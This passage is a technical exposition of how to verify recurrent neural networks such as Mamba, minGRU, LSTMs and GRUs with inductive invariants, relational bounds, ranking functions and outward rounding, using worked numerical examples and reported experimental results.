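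Suppose a lies within a_r of a central value a_c, u lies within u_r of u_c, and the largest possible a is a_hi. If h lies within r of c, we can split the error in predicting its next value into three parts:

(ah + u) − (a_c·c + u_c) = (a − a_c)c + a(h − c) + (u − u_c)

These parts are at most a_r|c|, a_hi·r and u_r in size. The centre and radius of the interval therefore change as follows:

c' = a_c·c + u_c

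r' = a_hi·r + a_r|c| + u_r

Setting c' = c and r' = r gives the steady interval:

c* = u_c/(1 − a_c)

r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_hi)

If h is within r* of c*, the same calculation shows that its next value is too. The interval passes the step check at every time step, and finding it takes no search.

For example, let a lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and u between 0.9 and 1.1. Then c* = 1/0.5 = 2 and r* = (0.1·2 + 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75, so the interval runs from 1.25 to 2.75. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is slightly loose, since the lowest value in the long run is 0.9/(1 − 0.4) = 1.5. This is because the formula's lower end uses the smallest a in the first part of the error, (a − a_c)c, but the largest a in the second part, a(h − c).

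However, the channel starts at 0, outside the interval, so the condition passes the induction step but fails the base case. It describes the network only in the limit of an infinitely long input. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with a = 0.5 and u between 0.9 and 1.1. After two steps, h can be 0.5·0.9 + 0.9 = 1.35, even though the steady interval, from 1.8 to 2.2, seems to prove that h stays above 1.45. To cover short inputs as well, the interval must include the path from 0, which makes it much wider.

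### Certificates for a repeated context

Xie and Alanwar use both kinds of interval to certify text classifiers. The input is a context, which repeats a fixed passage some number of times, followed by the document to classify. An attacker may alter every token within set limits, and differently in each copy of the passage. One certificate covers only the infinitely long context, while a stronger one covers every number of copies, including none, and takes the same time to compute however many there are. For networks with several layers, they compute the intervals one layer at a time, using each layer's intervals as input limits for the next.

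Neither certificate covers other contexts. Another version covers every sequence made from a given set of tokens, but in the tests it was useful mainly for a single repeated token. For a single token, with the models trained for certification, it succeeded for 85.5% of documents on Mamba and 75.7% on minGRU. It certified no documents with sets of 8 or 64 tokens.

The difference between the infinite and the general case is large in practice. For models with ordinary training and a perturbation of 10^−8, the infinite-context certificate succeeded for 84% to 93.5% of documents, while the certificate for every number of copies succeeded for at most 0.5%.

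Training can narrow this gap, but not reliably if it penalises wide intervals only on finite inputs. In Mamba and minGRU, a channel's input is scaled by roughly 1 − a, so the interval of a channel that forgets slowly also widens slowly. For example, if h ← ah + (1 − a)v, with v between −1 and 1 and a = 0.9999, the radius is only 0.05 after 512 steps but eventually approaches 1. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving a closer to 1, without narrowing the infinite-context interval.

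To close the loophole, Xie and Alanwar either computed the penalty from intervals that cover unlimited contexts or set a minimum rate at which a channel forgets. They tested these additions on film reviews, with attacks that replace words with synonyms. The table shows the average change in accuracy on unaltered text over three training runs, compared with a similar training method without the additions.

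| Addition to training | minGRU | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for every number of copies, and a 512-token cap | −0.3 points | −9.9 points |
| Penalty for the infinite context only | −1.1 points | −2.2 points |
| 128-token cap only | +0.5 points | −0.9 points |

With the combination in the first row, minGRU reached 83.7% accuracy and had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of documents, only 2.8 points below the share certified with no context. Mamba's results varied widely between runs, and two of the three runs fell below 78% accuracy.

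The full drop in score is larger than these figures suggest, because the comparison method already trains for robustness. Models of several types scored between 85.8% and 90.8% with ordinary training. The cap also limits memory. With a cap of 512 tokens, the state held no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 neutral words. All of these models were small, with two layers of width 64.

### When the state rotates

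Separate intervals fail badly when the recurrence rotates the state. Consider again the network with two values and no ReLU, in which

x' = 0.6(x + y) + w/2, y' = 0.6(y − x) + w/2, and |w| ≤ ε.

Without the input, each step turns the point (x, y) by 45 degrees and shrinks its distance from zero by a factor of about 0.85. The smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide, so the interval bounds grow by a factor of 0.85·√2 = 1.2 per step. By step 50 they allow values of about 22,700ε, although the real state stays within about 4.7ε of zero.

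A disk has no corners, so rotating it doesn't make it larger. Xie and Alanwar therefore use one disk for each rotating pair of values, and in this example its radius never exceeds 4.7ε. Disks overestimate the set of reachable states, because each input moves the state along a line segment and the disk has to contain the whole segment. But the disk's radius is at most π/2, or about 1.57, times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state, and this factor doesn't grow over time.

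Intervals and disks were compared on two trained models with rotating states. Looseness was measured as the loss of the classifier's margin that the bounds allow, divided by the loss that small changes can really cause. With intervals, this ratio was around 10^65 even without any context, and with 1,024 tokens of context, for almost every document, the numbers became too large for the computer to store. With disks, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every context length, and the infinite-context certificate succeeded for 89% of documents on one model and 93.5% on the other.

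A disk is awkward for a feed-forward verifier, since x² + y² ≤ r² isn't linear. But bounds on sums and differences also solve this example. Consider the octagon given by

|x| ≤ 4ε, |y| ≤ 4ε, |x + y| ≤ 5.8ε, |x − y| ≤ 5.8ε.

After one step, each value is at most 0.6·5.8ε + 0.5ε = 3.98ε in size. The new sum is 1.2y + w, which is at most 5.8ε in size, and the new difference is 1.2x, up to sign, which is at most 4.8ε in size. Every step therefore preserves the octagon, and all its constraints are linear.

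For other angles, a regular polygon with N sides works as long as the recurrence scales the state by a factor below cos(π/N). Eight sides are enough for a factor of 0.92, but a factor of 0.99 needs 23.

### LSTMs and GRUs

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and GRUs use *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. Each gate depends on both the hidden state and the input. In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues suggested that their technique could be extended to both designs and left this for future work.

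The induction argument applies unchanged to gated networks, since the memory values can still be treated as bounded inputs. But checking the induction step is harder, because gated networks multiply neuron values together and use smooth functions such as tanh in place of ReLUs. Lin and Hong point out that splitting an interval makes the approximation of tanh tighter but not exact.

Bounds that grow linearly with time are also a poor fit for LSTMs and GRUs, whose hidden values always lie between −1 and 1. A constant bound therefore holds without any search, but it is hard to find a bound tight enough to prove a property of interest.

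Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM for which separate intervals can't do this. It has two units, its gates are constant, and it uses the same rotating matrix U as the example above:

c' = (1 − γ)c + γ·tanh(Uh + x/2), h' = γ·tanh(c'), with γ ≈ 0.9997.

Here h and c each hold two values that start at 0, and x is an input of size at most ε that affects both units equally. The network *contracts*, so the effects of old inputs die away and its hidden state stays within a region whose size is proportional to ε. But near zero, the interval bounds grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step until tanh stops them. If the interval for each hidden value runs from −ν to ν, the growth stops only when

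ν = γ·tanh(tanh(1.2ν)),

which gives ν ≈ 0.47 in the limit of small ε. The final interval is therefore at least 0.94 wide for every ε above 0, nearly half of the full range from −1 to 1. With ε = 10^−8, the intervals reached half of their final width after 90 steps. In 2,000 random runs, the real values at step 400 varied by less than 4·10^−8.

A linear bound doesn't help. It passes the step check at every t only if its slope is at least about 0.033, however small ε is. After about 30 steps, such a bound exceeds 1, the limit that every LSTM satisfies anyway.

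The octagon does help, because tanh never increases the size of a value, or of the sum or difference of two values. Every step therefore preserves the same four limits on the hidden values, provided that the cell values c obey those limits divided by γ. Each hidden value then stays within 4ε of 0 forever, so a few linear constraints on sums and differences are enough to verify this LSTM, although separate bounds are not. Control engineers can also build invariant sets from proofs of contraction or from Lyapunov functions, which measure a kind of energy that decreases over time.

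The constant gates make this example unusually simple, but trained networks showed a similar problem. Xie and Alanwar found that small disturbances typically died away in their LSTMs and GRUs, while the interval bounds grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token. They also measured the largest change to a single token for which they could certify the answer. With intervals, this limit fell to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value or less within 16 steps, and from 128 steps on they could certify nothing.

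Zonotopes, which track relationships between neurons much as star sets do, did better. On most documents, the largest ones tested still certified changes at least a tenth as large as the initial limit at a distance of 128 tokens for the GRUs and 512 for the LSTMs. Larger zonotopes worked over longer distances but took more computation. CROWN, which bounds neurons by linear functions, met the same standard at 64 tokens on all the documents tested, but one bound took nearly three minutes to compute.

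The minGRU, whose gates depend only on the input, has certificates for unlimited contexts. For LSTMs and GRUs, Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any type of fixed-size set can stay tight at every length.

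## Properties that resist the method

Bounds on single neurons don't describe how two neurons are related, what happened at an earlier step, or how a second run of the network would behave. Properties that depend on this information need a different invariant or an extra variable. Properties that require something to happen eventually, with no deadline, need a different kind of proof.

### Relations between neurons

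Suppose a network contains two identical copies of the neuron from the earlier examples and outputs their difference:

h_1 = ReLU(m_1 + x), h_2 = ReLU(m_2 + x), y = h_1 − h_2, with x between −3 and 3.

Both neurons start at 0 and receive the same inputs, so the output is always 0. The tightest separate bounds let each hidden value lie between 0 and 3t, so the two could differ by up to 3t. The verifier's query is slightly tighter because both neurons must share one input, but it still allows m_1 = 3(t−1), m_2 = 0 and x = 0, which gives an output of 3(t−1). Curved bounds wouldn't help, because each neuron can reach its limit.

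The claim |h_1 − h_2| ≤ 1, however, can be proved by a one-step induction that assumes only the claim itself. Since |ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)| ≤ |p − q| and the input cancels, the new difference is at most |m_1 − m_2|. The same argument works with 0 in place of 1, which proves that the output is exactly 0. The property itself is therefore worth trying as the invariant before searching for slopes.

The linear template can also bound the difference between two neurons. If the second neuron multiplies its input by 1.01, the difference can grow by 0.03 per step, and |m_1 − m_2| ≤ 0.03(t−1) passes the step check for every t. Like any growing bound, it eventually exceeds a fixed limit, so it proves that the difference stays below 1 for only 33 steps.

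*DiffRNN* (2020) uses this idea to compare two recurrent networks with different weights. It introduces a variable for the difference between their hidden states at each step, instead of relying only on bounds for each network.

### Two runs of the same network

Robustness often means that a small change to any input sequence has only a small effect on the output, so it involves comparing two runs of the network. Jacoby and colleagues avoided this comparison by repeating one fixed input vector, which kept the input limits the same at every step.

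The limits on a recorded sequence differ from step to step and are not a linear function of t. The verifier can check each step with its own limits, but then a single query no longer covers all steps. Using the widest limits at every step would keep the single query but would not distinguish a tiny change to the recording from a completely different recording.

A query can cover every sequence, however long, with just two copies of the snapshot network, one with input x and the other with input x + d, where |d| ≤ 0.01. For the original neuron, bounding the two memory values separately allows them to differ by 297 at step 100. But the bound |m − m'| ≤ 0.01(t−1) is inductive and limits the difference to 0.99. For h = ReLU(0.5m + x), the difference never exceeds 0.02, while separate bounds allow almost 6.

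A classifier that gives more than one answer can't keep the same answer under every small change to every sequence, because some sequences lie on the boundary between two answers. A realistic property therefore covers only sequences where the top answer leads by some margin. For example, if no score can change by more than 0.02, an answer that leads by more than 0.04 will still lead after the change.

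According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), most existing methods for such comparisons make a copy of the network for each run. For each pair of matching neurons, the paper adds a *relational neuron* that represents their difference and has its own range. Suppose two matching sums both lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.01. Separate ranges allow the ReLU outputs to differ by as much as 1, but the relational range limits the difference to 0.01. If both sums are negative, the outputs are equal.

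Bounding the difference for each neuron separately can still fail. Consider this layer, again with x between −3 and 3:

h_1 = ReLU(0.6m_1 + 0.6m_2 + x), h_2 = ReLU(−0.6m_1 + 0.6m_2 + x).

The constant bounds on a single run, 18.75 and 7.5, rely on memory values never being negative. A difference between two runs can be negative, and then the weight of −0.6 adds to the next difference. Separate limits on the two neurons' differences, δ_1 and δ_2, grow as 0.05(1.2^t − 1). By step 33 they exceed 18.75, a limit on the differences that the single-run bounds already guarantee.

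A relational template solves this, as it did for the rotating states in the previous section. Every step preserves the limits

|δ_1| ≤ 0.08, |δ_2| ≤ 0.08, |δ_1 + δ_2| ≤ 0.116, |δ_1 − δ_2| ≤ 0.116.

Before the ReLUs, each new difference is at most 0.6·0.116 + 0.01 = 0.0796 in size. Their sum is at most 1.2·0.08 + 0.02 = 0.116, and the gap between them is at most 1.2·0.08 = 0.096. The ReLUs then multiply each difference by some factor between 0 and 1, which can't break any of the four limits. So changing every input by 0.01 never changes either hidden value by more than 0.08.

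### Events in the past

When the inputs of the one-neuron network lie between 0 and 3, the property "if the first input was positive, every output is positive" is true because the hidden value never falls. But the verifier's constraints allow t = 5, m = 0 and x = 0, which gives an output of 0.

This state is reachable, since five inputs of 0 lead to it. The assignment is a false alarm only because the first input was not positive in that run, and the snapshot network doesn't contain the first input. No condition on t and m can prove the property, even one that describes the reachable states exactly.

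The remedy is to add a variable f that stores the first input and never changes. From step 2 onwards, m ≥ f is an invariant:

- At step 1, the hidden value is x, which is f.
- At later steps, it is m + x. This is at least f because x is not negative.

If f is positive, every output is therefore positive.

Tracking other events requires other variables. The largest input so far, M, follows the rule M' = M + ReLU(x − M), which takes one extra ReLU. With M, we can prove that the output is always at least the largest input so far. A property that refers to the input three steps ago needs three extra memory values. Bollig uses a similar device in a proof about finite automata, pairing each state with the last letter read, which multiplies the number of states by the size of the alphabet. Some properties, such as "the current input differs from every earlier input", need a list that grows at every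 step.

### Events that must eventually happen

Hosseini and colleagues compare three methods for "always" and "eventually" properties. Bounded search examines every run up to a fixed number of steps. Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier state, because it can then repeat that loop forever. The third method uses an inductive invariant. In the table, "yes" means the method can succeed for some systems.

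| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasso search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inductive invariant | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An invariant can refute the claim that a condition eventually holds by proving that it never does. For example, the neuron h = ReLU(0.5m + 1) takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and the invariant m < 2 proves that it never reaches 2. Lasso search fails here because no state occurs twice.

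Lasso search has the advantage over an invariant when only some runs avoid the event. In the original one-neuron network, the property "the output eventually reaches 10" is false because the state loops at 0 if every input is 0. An invariant can't prove that the output never reaches 10, since four inputs of 3 take it to 12.

As printed, however, the lasso algorithm can report that a true property is false. It compares the set of states possible at one step with the set possible at an earlier step, and treats any overlap as a loop. Suppose x starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 per step. The property "x eventually reaches 10" is true of every run. But x can be 1 at the start of one run and after the first step of another, so the sets overlap and the algorithm returns "false". A sound version must find the same state twice within a single run.

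This matters in the pendulum experiment by Hosseini and colleagues because the pendulum starts from an uncertain position. They searched up to 20 steps to check whether a recurrent policy eventually swings it close to upright. Interval bounds alone settled none of the queries. For the policy with two recurrent layers of 10 neurons, three of the four queries timed out after 10,000 seconds.

Of the three methods, only bounded search can prove that an event eventually happens, and it needs a single deadline, counted in steps from the start, that holds for every run. The liveness proofs in whiRL 2.0 also established a deadline, by showing that the event happens within any k consecutive steps. When no single deadline holds for every run, the usual tool is a *ranking function*, a quantity that can't go below 0 and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the event happens.

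In the earlier example x' = ReLU(x − 1), where no single deadline works for every starting value, x itself is a ranking function. A single query can check whether any step leaves x positive but lowers it by less than 1. The query is UNSAT, so every run reaches 0. The proof needs a fixed minimum decrease, because x' = 0.5x also decreases at every step but never reaches 0 from a positive start.

An invariant can provide the missing deadline. Suppose the inputs to the one-neuron network lie between −3 and 3 for five steps and between −3 and −1 afterwards. The hidden value is at most 15 after step 5 and then falls by at least 1 per step until it reaches 0, which takes at most 15 more steps.

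Hosseini and colleagues also tested properties that combine "always" and "eventually", but only with deadlines. In a simulation with two or four agents and an equal number of landmarks, one property required the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there for t steps. The other required it to keep returning to a landmark within t steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with t, for t up to 9.

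The paper reports that only the first property held for any of the systems. As printed, this is impossible, because an agent that meets the first property also meets the second. The text describes the two properties in the opposite order from the formulas, so the labels may have been switched.

### Disproving a property

A SAT answer may describe an unreachable state, so Hosseini and colleagues' method must return "unknown" instead of "false" when it finds a violation using approximate sets. Their lasso search needs exact sets for the same reason.

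A verifier can find the earlier inputs without unrolling the network by working backwards one step at a time. For the one-neuron network with a bound of slope 4, suppose an output of at least 15 within five steps counts as a failure. The verifier might return m = 12 and x = 3 at step 5. It then searches for a memory value at step 4 and an input that together produce 12.

The bound allows m = 12 and x = 0, but m cannot reach 12 at step 4, because the memory value at step 3 is at most 8 and one input can raise it only to 11. The search has to go back and choose again. The failed query rules out every value above 11 at step 4, not only 12. The search could never exclude these values one at a time, because there are infinitely many between 11 and 12.

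If the next choice at step 4 is 10, the search can continue back through 7 at step 3 and 4 at step 2. It fails at step 1, where the memory is 0 and an input of 3 produces only 3. Only the values 9, 6, 3 and 0 lead back to the start. The queries are small, but there may be many of them, and in a wide layer each choice involves many memory values.

### No procedure settles every case

For the systems Hosseini and colleagues study, a verifier with enough computing time can decide any property built from linear inequalities over a fixed horizon. Their proof that the problem is undecidable over an unbounded horizon uses an environment that returns the agent's last action as the next observation. This leaves a question about the recurrent network alone, which earlier work had shown to be undecidable. They also point out an error in an earlier proof for agents without memory. The error was trying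 to build a discontinuous function out of ReLUs, since any combination of ReLUs is continuous.

Bollig's undecidability proof shows that a property can be hard to prove even when all hidden values are small. Each hidden neuron in its construction holds the probability that a randomised machine is in a particular state, so bounding each neuron between 0 and 1 is trivial. The difficulty is in working out which combinations of values can occur together.

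A violation in Bollig's problem is a finite string with a high enough score. Running the network on all strings in order of length would eventually find a violation if one existed. If a sound method could also prove every true property, running the two side by side would decide every case, but the problem is undecidable. So every sound proof method fails to prove some true properties, whatever shape of invariant it uses.

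### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs above treat weights and hidden values as real numbers, but computers usually store them as floating-point numbers with limited precision. As a result, the verifier can make rounding errors, and the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues reported an example of the first problem, a numerical instability that affected six of the 114 combinations of network and horizon. RnnVerify only missed some proofs in those cases, which does no harm, but comparing the number of proofs wouldn't reveal a false one.

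Outward rounding prevents this kind of error by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so the computed interval contains the exact one. In 2026, Xie and Alanwar used it to recheck most of their certificates in two rounds, the larger of which covered 208,020, and none failed. The method assumes that library functions such as the exponential are accurate to within two units in the last digit. Xie and Alanwar measured errors of at most about one unit but did not prove an upper bound.

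One check of the inductive step enlarges an interval slightly, applies the update, and confirms that the outward-rounded result lies inside the enlarged interval. In one set of 15,400 tests, this check failed once, on a channel whose old state would take about 10^14 tokens to decay. Each update shrinks that channel's enlarged interval too little to offset the rounding error.

With outward rounding, every certificate for the LSTMs and GRUs failed because the interval bounds amplified the rounding errors from the roughly 1,460 unchanged tokens surrounding the altered token.

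Even a proof computed without error may not hold for the network as it actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In double precision with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. They built classifiers that detect such differences and change their answers on particular computers. None of the verifiers they tested detected this behaviour. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it describes the ideal network rather than the floating-point computation.

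Recurrent networks feed each rounding error into the next step. Suppose the one-neuron network runs in single precision, rounds to the nearest number and receives an input of 3 at every step. Above 2^24, or about 16.8 million, single precision cannot represent odd numbers. Soon after that, rounding makes the hidden value grow by 4 per step instead of 3. The bound 3t, which holds at every step in real arithmetic, fails at step 5,592,409. At 100 steps per second, the network reaches that step after about 15.5 hours. A slope of 4 holds in both kinds of arithmetic but gives weaker limits on the output.

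In a Mamba model that Xie and Alanwar examined, 11% of the first layer's decay factors rounded to exactly 1 in single precision. At those steps, the deployed model carries the previous state forward without the slight decay present in the real-number model. Xie and Alanwar's certificates therefore apply only to the real-number model. Szász and colleagues suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, because its rounding errors have a known bound that a proof can include.
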